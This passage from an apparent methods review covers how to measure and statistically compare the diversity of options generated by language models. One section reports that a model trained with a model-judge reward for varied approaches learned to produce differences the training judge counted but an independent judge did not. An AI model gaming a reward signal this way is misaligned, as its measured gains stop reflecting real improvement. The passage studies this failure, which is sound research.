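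(For entropy, the table assumes as many regions as options.) When one of ten options repeats another, the mean pairwise distance is still 0.98, because only one of the 45 pairs is a duplicate. The mean nearest-neighbour distance falls to 0.80, because two of the ten options now have a copy.

Duplicates lower the mean pairwise distance less in larger sets. Suppose a set contains 50 different ideas, each appearing twice, and the average distance between different ideas is 0.7. Of the 4,950 pairs, 50 are duplicates, so the mean pairwise distance is 0.693, only 0.007 lower than without duplicates, even though half the set is redundant. The mean pairwise distances that Terwiesch and colleagues reported therefore describe the overall spread of ideas but give almost no information about repeats and near-duplicates.

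### Where the scores fail or disagree

*Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) shows that the average distance between options can be a misleading measure of diversity. Its example places 16 points in a square with sides of length 1. The average distance is 0.91, the highest possible, when four points sit at each corner, but only 0.71 when the points are spread evenly over the square. Someone who selected 16 options to maximise this score could therefore end up with four ideas, each appearing four times.

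They propose that a good score should rise whenever any distance rises, fall whenever a copy replaces a unique item, and change smoothly. None of the 14 existing measures they examined has all three properties. Their counterexample for the order-2 score also works for the others. Recall the options "talk to the neighbour" (A), "talk to the neighbour and offer to walk the dog" (B) and "offer to walk the dog" (C). Suppose the similarities are 0.45 between A and B, 0.92 between B and C, and 0.07 between A and C. Replacing B with a second copy of C has these effects:

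| Score | A, B, C | A, C, C |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Minimum spanning tree length | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Vendi Score | 1.86 | 1.89 |
| Distinct count | 3 | 2 |

Every distance-based score rises and only the distinct count falls, even though the list now contains an exact duplicate. This happens because B was already close to C and somewhat similar to A. Mironov and Prokhorenkova constructed two scores that have all three properties, but did not test either on real data. The calculation becomes impractical for large sets, but it would be quick for ten options, which have only 1,013 subsets of two or more.

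Su and colleagues tested their 21 scores on sets of 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia. They varied the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were distributed over the topics, and how different the topics were, then checked whether each score put the sets in the right order. Graph Entropy, a score based on a network of links between the texts, did best, with an average correlation of 0.88 over the three tests, where 1 is a perfect order. Nearest-neighbour distance reached 0.82 and the Vendi Score 0.77. Mean pairwise distance did about half as well on these texts as on simulated data, and they advise against using it. They recommend minimum spanning tree length for detecting how different the topics are, and either that or nearest-neighbour distance for detecting the number of topics. This ranking may not hold for short lists, such as ten suggestions.

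The choice of score can also decide which prompting method looks best. Ibrahim and colleagues generated 150 answers per task with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Having the model name five broad directions and then write 30 answers in each gave the largest average gains in mean pairwise distance, distance to the centre and entropy over clusters. Showing the model three earlier answers and asking for something different gave the largest gains in nearest-neighbour distance and minimum spanning tree length. A likely reason is that the five directions push groups of answers apart, while answers within one direction can still be close together because the model writes them separately.

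*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 11 diversity scores because no single one gives a complete evaluation. With that many scores, some will probably favour one method or the other by chance, so a researcher should choose the main scores before looking at the results.

### Text length and shared format

Longer texts look more repetitive on many scores. Shaib and colleagues scored complete news articles, averaging 452 words, and the first three sentences of the same articles, averaging 76 words. The compression ratio was 2.62 for the complete articles and 2.37 for the openings. When they cut all texts to the length of the shortest summary, both sets scored 2.27.

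Length also affects scores that use embeddings. Before the cut, the six models' average BERTScore similarity ranged from 0.667 to 0.702. Afterwards it ranged from 0.670 to 0.674, so nearly all of the difference between models had come from length or from the text that was removed. The cut also changed which model had the highest compression ratio, from StableLM, which wrote the longest summaries, to Llama 2.

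Cutting texts to the same length discards everything after the cut, and adding a source with shorter texts means recalculating the scores of all the others. For options, it is easier to request a fixed length, such as one sentence, and report the average word count with every score.

A shared format makes options look more alike than they are. If every option begins with "Consider the following approach" or restates the problem, those words affect its embedding. Numbering, headings and stock openings should be removed before scoring. Differences in style matter most in comparisons of prompts, because an instruction to be creative may also make the descriptions longer or more colourful, which could raise the score without adding any new ideas.

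### The choice of embedding model

The embedding model determines which differences affect the score. Su and colleagues found that scores from a model built to capture writing style could not detect differences in meaning. Results can also differ between models that capture meaning. With the small model MiniLM, mean pairwise distance was weak at detecting both the number of topics and their balance. With Qwen3-Embedding it was reasonable at both, and with E5 it was good only at detecting balance.

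Even when two models put sets in the same order, their scores have different scales. Wu and Farnia compared the training data of the open model OLMo with the model's own continuations of the same text openings. They used a conditional version of the Vendi Score, which divides the score for openings and continuations together by the score for the openings alone. The same 20,000 text fragments gave these results:

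| Embedding model and similarity rule | Training data | OLMo, random sampling | OLMo, most probable token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding, Gaussian | 339 | 297 | 219 |
| T5, Gaussian | 49.7 | 39.6 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3-Embedding, polynomial | 8.7 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-Embedding, cosine | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

The order is the same in every row, so the conclusion that OLMo's output is less varied than its training data does not depend on the setup. But the training data's score ranges from 2.7 to 339 across the rows, so no single score can be taken as the actual number of different texts.

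Much of the difference comes from how similar each method rates unrelated texts. The Gaussian rule pushes the similarity of distant texts towards 0, while plain cosine similarity often leaves it well above 0. For 100 options with no near-duplicates, the Vendi Score is 100 if every pair has a similarity of 0, 45 if every pair has a similarity of 0.3, and 19 if every pair has a similarity of 0.5. One embedding model might give unrelated options a similarity of 0.3 and another 0.5, so the same list would appear more than twice as diverse with the first model. Its mean pairwise distance would be 0.7 with the first model and 0.5 with the second.

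Scores from different embedding models, or from different versions of one model, cannot be compared. A researcher can make a score easier to interpret by using the same embedding model to score two reference sets, one with paraphrases of a single option and one with options for unrelated requests. If these sets have mean pairwise distances of 0.1 and 0.8, a score of 0.3 is low. Saving the original texts lets others rescore them with a different model.

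### The number of texts

Effective numbers grow with the size of the sample. Wu and Farnia also scored the continuations of a larger model, OLMo 3 7B, at several sample sizes:

| Text fragments | Training data | OLMo 3, random sampling | OLMo 3, most probable token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 86.9 | 81.8 | 71.9 |
| 5,000 | 138.8 | 128.5 | 107.9 |
| 10,000 | 220.3 | 198.3 | 158.5 |
| 20,000 | 339.2 | 298.4 | 227.4 |

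With 20,000 fragments, even the least varied output scores 227, while the training data scores 220 with 10,000, so comparing these unequal samples would have reversed the result. Equal samples avoid this, but the size of the gap still depends on the sample size. With random sampling, the model falls 6% short of the training data at 2,500 fragments and 12% short at 20,000. Wu and Farnia prove that, on average, the entropy behind the score is too low in a finite sample and never falls as the sample grows.

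The order-2 score hardly changed as the sample grew. For the training data in the first OLMo experiment, it was 67.3 with 10,000 fragments and 67.4 with 20,000, while the order-1 score rose from 221 to 339. Order 2 is based on the average squared similarity over all pairs, and such averages stabilize quickly as the sample grows. However, rare texts have little influence on the order-2 score, so it can miss variety that only a larger sample reveals.

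Unlike mean pairwise distance, nearest-neighbour distance and the average link length in a spanning tree tend to fall as a set grows, because each new option may be close to an existing one. Like distinct counts, these two scores are comparable only between sets of equal size.

### Which scores to report

The distinct count, nearest-neighbour distance and mean pairwise distance are enough for a typical list of options. Nearest-neighbour distance shows close pairs that the merging rule used for the count missed, and mean pairwise distance describes the overall spread. In the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, the method that scored best on nearest-neighbour distance also scored best on minimum spanning tree length, and the method that scored best on mean pairwise distance also scored best on distance to the centre, so the two extra scores would probably add little.

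Mean pairwise distance is one of the three recommended scores, although Su and colleagues advise against it. It is a poor score on its own, but the other two measure what it misses, and it is the only one of the three that stays roughly constant as the set grows. For large pools from many sessions, the Vendi Score can replace nearest-neighbour distance, because the question is then usually whether a few ideas dominate. None of these scores shows whether readers notice the differences it measures, so that has to be tested separately.

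| Question | Score | Effect of a larger set | When to report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many different options are there? | Distinct count | Rises | Always, with the merging rule |
| Do options have close copies? | Nearest-neighbour distance | Usually falls | Lists, with the distinct count and mean pairwise distance |
| How different are two randomly chosen options? | Mean pairwise distance | Stays about the same | Always, but never alone |
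| Do a few ideas dominate? | Vendi Score | Rises | Large pools, with the distinct count and mean pairwise distance |
| Are all regions of a shared map covered evenly? | Entropy over clusters | Usually rises, then levels off | When several sources answer the same request |
| Do the options form a few tight groups? | Minimum spanning tree length (average link) | Usually falls | Optional, in place of nearest-neighbour distance |
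| How far are options from the most typical one? | Distance to the centre | Changes little | Optional, in place of mean pairwise distance |
| Does the wording repeat? | Compression ratio and self-repetition | Usually rises | Only if wording matters, with text length |

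## Checking a score against human judgment

A score is useful for comparing option sets only if it is higher for the sets that people would call more varied. To test this, a researcher needs sets whose diversity is already known, either because someone built them to be varied or repetitive, or because people rated them. The score passes if the more varied set in each comparison usually scores higher. Random guessing would get half of these comparisons right, so 60% is a poor result.

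### Sets with known diversity

Tevet and Berant (2020) developed the first systematic version of this test in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*. Crowd workers wrote sets of replies to a short text and had to vary the wording within each set. They also had to vary the content in some sets and keep it similar in others. For the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", a set with varied content included "Pretty much everything" and "Why do you even care?", while a set with similar content included "Not much" and "It was pretty dull".

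Because the wording varied in every set, only a score that responds to content could distinguish the two kinds of set. Word-overlap scores such as distinct-n did poorly. Scores based on neural language models did better, and human ratings did much better still. The neural models dated from around 2019, so their results are a poor guide to current embeddings.

In a second test, a model wrote the replies, and its temperature was used as a proxy for their diversity. This time the word-overlap scores did well. Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mostly changes the form of a text, not its content. Since a score can detect one kind of diversity but miss another, a researcher who wants to count different pieces of advice needs test sets in which the advice itself varies.

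Tevet and Berant also worked out how to ask people about diversity. In a pilot, raters gave varied sets low diversity ratings when the replies were poor. For the final task, Tevet and Berant therefore had raters judge the quality of one reply first, then told them to ignore quality when rating diversity. Raters also wrote their own reply before rating, which ensured they had read the prompt. Sets of more than ten replies were hard to judge. Rating a whole set worked better than rating every pair in it. Raters could not effectively separate variety of content from variety of form.

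### Different approaches or different phrasing

Mathematics is a demanding test for a diversity score because two correct solutions to a problem can look almost the same and still rest on different ideas. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, count two solutions as different approaches if they use different tools (algebra or geometry, for example), set the problem up differently, or take a different viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of pure geometry. Differences in notation or layout do not count.

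Seventeen annotators with engineering-related degrees labelled 80 pairs of solutions to 20 problems. Two annotators labelled each pair, and they agreed on 80% of the pairs. Half of the pairs were meant to share an approach, so guessing would produce about 50% agreement, and 80% corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.6. Agreement was 91% on algebra problems but 67% on geometry and on counting and probability. Lee and colleagues settled the 16 disputed pairs themselves.

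They first compared these labels with two scores: the share of two-word sequences not found in both solutions, and the cosine distance between the solutions' embeddings. Both scores were too high for some pairs and too low for others. In one example, two solutions used the discriminant of a quadratic equation but handled the algebra differently, while a third used another method with notation similar to the second's. Both scores were higher for the first and second solutions than for the second and third.

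Lee and colleagues trace these errors to two causes. The first is text that solutions share regardless of approach, such as restated conditions and setup steps. For the median problem, the average word in a solution appeared in 61% of correct solutions, and both scores did much worse on problems with more shared text. The second is paraphrase. Small changes, such as rewriting y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, were enough to place solutions with the same approach further apart than solutions with different approaches.

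A larger test covered five scores: the two above, Self-BLEU, the share of distinct equations, and a score that compares the embeddings of individual reasoning steps. Each comparison used two sets of four solutions, with one more approach in one set than in the other. The scores worked well for distinguishing sets with one approach from sets with two, but much worse for distinguishing two from three or three from four.

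Part of that drop comes from how the pairs are counted. Four solutions form six pairs. Moving from one approach to two changes four of those pairs from "same" to "different", while each further approach changes only one more. An average of noisy pair distances would therefore do worse in the harder comparisons even if it measured every pair equally well. The weakness still matters for option lists, because a prompt that adds one new option to an already varied list makes this kind of small change.

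Rewarding surface variety during training can reduce the number of approaches a model uses. Lee and colleagues examined DIVER, a training method that can reward a model for using different words in its solutions. The wording became more varied, but 80.6% of the gain came from solutions that shared an approach. For one small model, 16 correct solutions covered an average of 2.30 approaches before training, 1.52 after training with this reward, and 1.79 after training that rewarded only correct answers.

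### Similar meaning in different forms

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had eight annotators rate 90 pairs of answers to Infinity-Chat requests, with three annotators per pair. They first rated overall similarity from 1 to 5, then in a second round rated similarity in meaning (what the answers say) and form (how they are written) separately. Overall similarity correlated more strongly with meaning (0.71, with form held constant) than with form (0.33, with meaning held constant).

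Embedding similarity had a correlation of only 0.42 with the meaning ratings and 0.14 with the form ratings, and the 0.14 was not significantly different from zero. A score that uses the same embedding model but matches individual sentences reached 0.61 for meaning, and even BLEU reached 0.54. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, above the 0.8 that some studies treat as a sign of duplication, but the annotators rated the pair 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

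These correlations may not carry over to ordinary answers, because Qiu and colleagues chose the pairs to cover a range of embedding similarities and edited some to differ more in form. The advantage of sentence matching is also uncertain with only 90 pairs.

Qiu and colleagues then applied 25 measures to 18 models, using at least 30 answers per model to each of 279 requests. For each measure, they calculated

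N = (R − B) / (R − W)

Here W is the average distance between two answers from the same model to the same request, B is the distance between answers from different models to the same request, and R is the distance between randomly paired answers to any requests. N is 1 if different models are as alike as repeated answers from one model, and 0 if they are as different as random pairs. For embeddings, N = (R − B) / (R − W) = (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101) = 0.91. It is 0.81 for sentence matching, 0.34 for BLEU and 0.12 for the way answers open. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models say similar things in different words. An embedding score alone would not show the difference in wording.

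The high N for embeddings is weaker evidence of shared ideas than it looks. R is large for any measure of content because random pairs mostly answer different requests. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same weakness in *Artificial Hivemind*. People who answered the same request would probably also get a high N, but the study has no human answers. In the raw distances, answers from different models are 74% further apart than answers from the same model (0.176 against 0.101).

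The choice of measure also affects whether models appear to be converging. Among 15 open models from five families, the embedding distance between models fell by 10.0% from 2024 to 2026, consistent with the decline Patel and colleagues found, but the sentence-matching distance rose by 9.6%. Some of that rise may have occurred because the models' answers also came to differ more in length, and a long answer contains sentences with no counterpart in a short one.

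The trend was clearer within each model. Of the 22 measures that changed significantly, 17 showed more repetition. This is evidence that newer models in these families are more repetitive, although the models also differ in size and architecture.

### Removing style by rewriting

The rewriting check by Terwiesch and colleagues suggests that most of the gap between people and models is not due to style, even if embeddings respond to wording as well as ideas. After the rewriting, about 80% of the gap between students and GPT-4 remained. For the ideas that GPT-4 wrote after seeing six successful examples, 90% remained.

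The check depends on a faithful rewrite. A model might drop a student's unusual details or add stock phrases of its own, which would make the human ideas look more alike and understate the remaining gap. Someone should compare a sample of the rewrites with the originals.

Terwiesch and colleagues also used rewriting to test whether GPT-4's ideas appealed to customers because of better sales writing. They rewrote the 200 student ideas in GPT-4's style and had new raters judge both versions. Average purchase interest rose by only 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 2.3. However, the correlation between the ratings of an idea's two versions was only 0.53. Much of the disagreement may be noise, because different people rated the two versions, but some rewrites may also have changed the idea.

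The rewriting result is compatible with the failures in mathematics. Embeddings separate topics fairly well, and products for students range from laundry hampers to smoothie makers. Solutions to one mathematics problem share a topic and most of their text, so the differences that matter are small. Options for dealing with a barking dog fall in between. Earplugs and a complaint to the city differ in topic, but two ways of approaching the neighbour may differ only in a condition.

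Researchers can also test a diversity score without raters by rewriting the options. Rewording every option in a list while keeping the advice the same should barely change the score, but replacing one option with a paraphrase of another should lower it. If rewording changes the score as much as the replacement does, the score cannot be used to compare prompts that also change the writing style.

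In the student project *Evidence Against LLM Homogenization in Creative Writing*, Ghods, Liu and colleagues argue that the gap disappears once models get some context. When models continued stories that people had begun, their text was about as varied as the human originals on most measures. The students warn that their results are "more indicative of flaws with metrics measuring similarity" than of any general finding. Each continuation also followed a different human opening, which would make the texts differ even if the model added little variety of its own.

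### Comparing stories in threes

People may find it easier to say which of two texts is closer to a third than to rate similarity on a scale. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) used such triplets of texts to compare stories by people and by ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The human stories came from a Reddit forum where users write stories from a shared prompt. To limit copying, D K and Hatzel used only pairs of stories posted within 15 minutes of each other.

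Two annotators, one in India and one in Nigeria, judged each of 100 triplets. D K and Hatzel then compared three automatic methods with these judgments. In the first, GPT-5 chose the closer story directly. In the second, GPT-5 extracted each story's themes, actions and outcomes, and embeddings of these determined which story was closer. The third was a small model trained on synthetic judgments. The last three columns show each method's average agreement with the annotators:

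| Reference story | Two candidates | Triplets | Annotators agree | GPT-5 judge | Embeddings of story parts | Small trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human, model | 11 | 100% | 82% | 82% | 73% |
| Human | Two models | 11 | 73% | 68% | 50% | 50% |
| Model | Human, same model | 7 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Model | Human, other model | 28 | 89% | 91% | 88% | 91% |
| Model | Same model, other model | 18 | 89% | 83% | 89% | 83% |
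| Model | Two other models | 25 | 76% | 68% | 80% | 64% |
| All | | 100 | 86% | 81% | 82% | 77% |

The two annotators agreed with each other 86% of the time. In the other 14% of cases, any answer matches only one of them, so the highest possible average agreement is 86 + 14/2 = 93%. Compared with that limit, 82% is good.

However, easy comparisons between human and model stories raise the overall figure considerably. When the two candidates came from different models and neither model had written the reference, agreement was between 50% and 80%. A method that reliably distinguishes human writing from model writing may therefore be much less reliable for comparing two models or two prompts.

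D K and Hatzel used the embedding method to compare all ten models with people. When a model had written the reference, the human candidate was closer 9 to 17% of the time. Another person's story was closer than a model's only 31% of the time even when a person had written the reference. This second result would happen if model stories sat near the middle of the range, closer to most human stories than those are to each other. Human judges chose the model's story in 8 of 11 triplets, which could easily be chance, so their judgments alone are weak evidence for the second result.

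### Model judges of diversity

Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 group solutions by approach and used its groups as the standard in their larger test of the five scores. In early trials, GPT-5.2 often separated solutions that differed only in notation or an added verification step, so the final instructions listed differences to ignore. They developed these instructions on separate problems, so the 80 labelled pairs remained a fair test.

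GPT-5.2 matched 85% of the human labels. It differed on only 2 of the 64 pairs where both annotators had agreed. On the other 16 pairs, where the annotators disagreed and Lee and colleagues settled the label themselves, it must therefore have matched only 6, which is no better than guessing. All of the study's conclusions held when Claude Sonnet 5 replaced GPT-5.2 as the judge.

A judge's stated confidence can help identify unclear cases. In the story comparisons, GPT-5's judgments matched the annotators' 93% of the time when its confidence rating was highest, and about half the time when the rating was 2 or 3 out of 5. For some analyses, D K and Hatzel kept only the most confident judgments. This removes errors, but it can bias a comparison of two prompts if one produces more borderline cases.

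Asking a judge for an absolute rating is riskier. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared human and model ratings of stories on 11 aspects of creativity. People found stories by humans and models largely indistinguishable, while the model judge scored the two groups differently on every aspect. The model judge also gave every model-written story a perfect score for originality, among other aspects, so those scores could not be used to rank the model-written stories. The study rated single stories, but ratings of whole sets could also all reach the maximum. Asking which of two sets is more varied avoids that problem.

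A small comparison with human verdicts can rule out a useless judge, but it can't show much more. If a judge matches the human verdict on 15 of 18 prompts (83%), the 95% interval runs from about 59% to 96%, so the judge is probably better than chance but could be mediocre or excellent. Even 18 matches out of 18 would be compatible with a true agreement rate of 81%. More raters per prompt would make each human verdict more reliable, but they would not show how the judge does on other prompts. Eighteen prompts are also too few to show whether the judge is equally accurate for both methods that a study compares.

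A score or judge that passes such a check can still fail when it is used as a training reward. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025, *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*) trained a model to recommend cities, rewarding a high mean pairwise distance. Two cities dominated its 100 recommendations, much as points cluster in the corners of Mironov and Prokhorenkova's square. A reward based on the volume that the embeddings span produced a wider range of cities. But in mathematics, Lee and colleagues found that the volume reward gave slightly more approaches than ordinary training in a smaller model (1.85 against 1.79) and fewer in a larger one (1.51 against 1.76).

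Lee and colleagues also used a model judge as the reward. Qwen3.5, a 2026 open model, grouped the solutions during training, and solutions in small groups earned more. The table shows the average number of approaches among 16 correct solutions, according to that judge and to GPT-5.2, which played no part in the training:

| Version of the trained model | Qwen3.5 judge | GPT-5.2 judge |
|---|---|---|
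| Before training | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| Trained for correct answers | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| Also rewarded for varied approaches | 1.66 | 1.43 |

When GPT-5.2 was the judge, the model trained with the reward for variety produced fewer approaches than the one trained without it. The rewarded model had evidently learned to produce differences that Qwen3.5 counted but GPT-5.2 did not. The same can happen on a smaller scale when someone tries many prompts and keeps the one that a judge scores highest, so a different judge, or people, should confirm the chosen prompt's advantage on new requests.

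## Putting an error margin on a diversity score

A diversity score changes each time someone collects new options, even if it agrees with human judgment. Its *standard error* is the standard deviation of the score over many repetitions of the same study. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the score. The usual formulas for the standard error assume independent observations, but different pairs can include the same option, options can come from the same session, and sessions can use the same task. Ignoring any of these links usually makes the margin too narrow.

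### Pairs that share an option

The mean pairwise distance of 100 options is an average of 4,950 distances, and each option contributes to 99 of them. If the set includes one odd suggestion, all 99 of its distances will be large. Those distances all depend on a single draw, so they are not 99 independent pieces of evidence for variety.

Political scientists have the same problem with data on pairs of countries. Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, give the example of a new leader who changes a country's relations with all other countries at once. They simulated data sets of 20 to 150 units, including one with 100 units and therefore 4,950 pairs. Standard errors that ignored the fact that some pairs share a member were much smaller than the real variation.

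An average over all pairs is a type of *U-statistic*, a class that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding introduced in 1948. To find its error, we can split the distance between options i and j into four parts, as *U-centering as subset ANOVA* (2026) does for pairwise values in general:

dᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + aⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here μ is the average distance, aᵢ is how much further than average option i lies from options in general, and eᵢⱼ is whatever is peculiar to the pair. Let z be the variance of the a terms. Option i belongs to n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so aᵢ has a weight of 2/n in the average. Adding up n independent terms, each with variance (2/n)² × z, gives

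variance of the mean pairwise distance ≈ 4z/n

The pair-specific parts largely cancel out. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* puts their contribution at order 1/n², so it soon becomes negligible as n grows. If v is the variance of the individual distances, the exact formula is 4(n − 2)z/(n(n − 1)) + 2v/(n(n − 1)).

Suppose v is 0.01 and z is 0.002. Treating all 4,950 distances between 100 options as independent gives a standard error of √(0.01/4,950) = 0.0014. The correct value is about √(4 × 0.002/100) = 0.009, six times as large, so the 4,950 pairs give only as much precision as about 120 independent ones. With 200 options, the naive standard error halves to 0.0007 because the number of pairs quadruples, but the correct one falls only to 0.0063. For a single list of ten, the exact formula gives 0.031, so two lists from the same prompt could easily differ by 0.05.

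z can be estimated by calculating each option's mean distance to all the others, then taking the standard deviation of these means. The standard error is approximately twice that number divided by √n. For two independent sets, the standard error of the difference between their scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026) finds the same 4/n and 2/(n(n − 1)) terms for a related statistic that measures how different two samples are.

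### Options from the same session

The formula still assumes that the options are independent of one another, which is rarely true of a list. Fixation can keep a session's ideas on one theme, so that all of them are about equally far from the other sessions' ideas. The correlation r measures how alike two options from the same session are in this respect. With m options per session, the variance grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

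design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Even a small correlation can greatly reduce the effective sample size when the lists are long. For example, ten sessions of 100 options with r = 0.05 have a design effect of 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the 1,000 options are equivalent to 1,000/5.95, or about 170, independent ones.

Longer lists barely help, because ten sessions are equivalent to at most 10/0.05 = 200 independent options, however many options each session produces. A hundred sessions of ten options would be equivalent to about 690, though shorter lists also change what is measured. The same formula applies when one person rates many sets.

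The correlation can also be negative. A model that avoids repeating its earlier ideas may spread each list more evenly than chance would, and each option then adds slightly more information than an independent one would. Researchers who score each list separately don't need to know r. Each session gives one score, and the standard error is the standard deviation of these scores divided by the square root of the number of sessions.

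### Results from one task

A thousand sessions about products for college students can measure a model's diversity on that task very precisely, but they reveal little about the diversity of its advice on barking dogs. In the five datasets that Terwiesch and colleagues analysed, the gap between model and human ideas varied widely by task. Model ideas were more similar than human ideas by 0.193 for GPT-4's student products and by 0.158 for the consequences of imagined events, but only by 0.018 for unusual uses of objects. For problems in recycling and reuse, the gap ranged from 0.194 to 0.388, depending on the prompting method. Some of this variation comes from differences between models, since the smallest gap involved GPT-3, but no interval calculated from one of these tasks would have predicted the gaps on the others.

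For a claim about a model in general, it is therefore better to add tasks than sessions. Suppose the true difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the difference measured with one session per model has a further random error of 0.02. With 100 sessions per model, the standard error of the average difference depends on how they are divided:

| Tasks | Sessions per task | Standard error |
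|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.016 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.005 |

In the first row, the software would report a standard error of only 0.002, because data from a single task can't show how much tasks differ. The tasks should also resemble a random sample of the requests the claim is about, because using a hundred variations on one product brief is closer to using one task than a hundred.

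### Which published differences hold up

In their main comparison, Terwiesch and colleagues calculated one value per idea, its mean similarity to the other ideas in its pool, and compared the 200 student values with the 100 from GPT-4. This avoided the worst mistake, treating every pair of ideas as an observation. The two sets differed by 0.193, with t(298) = 33.89, where t is the difference divided by its standard error and 298 is the number of ideas minus two.

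This still treats the 300 values as independent, although values from the same pool depend on one another. If one idea is unusual by an amount a, its own value changes by a, which moves the pool's average by a/n. Each of the other n − 1 values also changes by a/(n − 1), which moves the average by another a/n in total. An analysis with one value per idea leaves out this second a/n, so its standard error is half of what it should be. With the correct standard error, t is about 17 instead of 34.

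Doubling the margins leaves some of the study's conclusions intact and removes others:

| Comparison | Difference in similarity | Published 95% interval | With doubled margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 vs students | 0.193 | 0.182 to 0.204 | 0.171 to 0.215 |
| GPT-4o, temperature 0 vs 1 | 0.061 | 0.048 to 0.074 | 0.035 to 0.087 |
| GPT-3 vs Dutch students | 0.018 | 0.013 to 0.022 | 0.009 to 0.027 |
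| GPT-4 with vs without example ideas | 0.014 | 0.001 to 0.027 | −0.012 to 0.040 |
| Pool of four vendors' models vs students | 0.010 | −0.002 to 0.022 | −0.014 to 0.034 |

With the corrected margin, the effect of adding examples to the prompt is no longer significant. The pool of four models could fall short of the students by as much as 0.034, which further weakens the claim that it was as good as humans. GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro 2.0 and DeepSeek R1 trailed the students by only 0.017 to 0.021. The corrected margin for such a difference is about 0.025, so the data do not show that any of these three models was less varied than the students. Terwiesch and colleagues nevertheless write that no single model came close to human diversity.

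Some margins widen further when ideas come from the same session. GPT-4 produced its 100 ideas in a single running list, so they count as one session. If r was 0.05, they were equivalent to about 17 independent ideas. The students' ideas are less affected because each student contributed only about four. Even with both corrections, the gap of 0.193 would be about eight standard errors.

We can't estimate how much sessions differ from a single session, so r = 0.05 is only a guess. Repeated sessions give better evidence. Meincke and colleagues ran most of their prompts in ten sessions each, nearly all with the same version of GPT-4. On that version, even the prompt with the most varied ideas had an average similarity of 0.348, compared with 0.243 for student ideas. It is therefore safe to conclude that this version of GPT-4 produced less varied ideas than a crowd of students on this task.

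The small gap between GPT-3 and the Dutch students is less certain. The 42 students gave about 18 ideas each. With r = 0.05 for both sources, t would fall from the corrected 3.8 to about 2.7, and with r = 0.2 it would be about 1.8, which is not significant.

For the newer models, the 100 scored ideas included only about five from each list, so the design effect was probably small. If r were 0.05, scoring all 2,000 ideas from each model would have roughly halved the margins without any new requests.

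### Resampling whole sessions

The *bootstrap* estimates an error margin without a formula. Given ten session scores, software draws ten at random with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all, and calculates their average. It repeats this thousands of times, and the interval spans the middle 95% of the averages. The software must draw whichever unit was independently repeated, which is whole sessions for a claim about one task and whole tasks, with all their sessions, for a claim about tasks in general.

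Resampling individual options would ignore which session each came from and distort the scores. An option drawn twice is at distance 0 from its copy. In a resample of 100 options, about 63% have at least one copy, so the nearest-neighbour distance falls sharply. The mean pairwise distance falls by 1% on average for 100 options and by 10% for ten. Scoring each session before resampling avoids this distortion.

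For scores that only make sense for a pool of many sessions, the *jackknife* is safer. It recalculates the score k times, leaving out a different one of the k sessions each time. The standard error is √((k − 1)/k × S), where S is the sum of the squared differences between these k scores and their average. The jackknife works well for averages such as the mean pairwise distance but is less reliable for distinct counts, which also fall because leaving out a session makes the pool smaller.

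Bootstrap intervals are too narrow when there are few units. With only five or ten session scores, an ordinary t interval is better, since it multiplies the standard error by 2.78 for five scores or 2.26 for ten, instead of 1.96. To model the individual distances, for example to test whether pairs from the same session are closer together, researchers can use the standard errors that Aronow and colleagues propose. These allow for correlation between any two pairs that share a member, and in the simulations they appear reliable from about 50 to 100 units. For options in lists, the correction would also have to allow for shared sessions.

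A *permutation test* checks whether a difference between two prompts could be due to chance. If the prompts are equally good, it is arbitrary which prompt each session is labeled with. The software shuffles these labels many times and recalculates the difference each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one. The software must shuffle the labels between whole sessions, because shuffling them between individual options would again treat the options as independent.

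The number of sessions limits how small the p-value from a permutation test can be. With three sessions for each of two prompts, the six sessions can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/20 = 0.10, so no difference could be significant at the 5% level. The minimum is 0.029 with four sessions per prompt and about 0.00001 with ten.

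### Comparing prompts on the same tasks

Tasks differ in how varied their answers are, and this can hide a difference between prompts. In the following made-up example, each number is the mean pairwise distance for one task, averaged over several sessions:

| Task | Prompt A | Prompt B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barking dog | 0.42 | 0.46 | +0.04 |
| Name for a shop | 0.71 | 0.73 | +0.02 |
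| Odd measurement | 0.55 | 0.60 | +0.05 |
| Conflict at work | 0.38 | 0.41 | +0.03 |
| Gift for a colleague | 0.66 | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Saving water | 0.60 | 0.64 | +0.04 |
| Exam nerves | 0.45 | 0.48 | +0.03 |
| Use for an empty car park | 0.75 | 0.79 | +0.04 |

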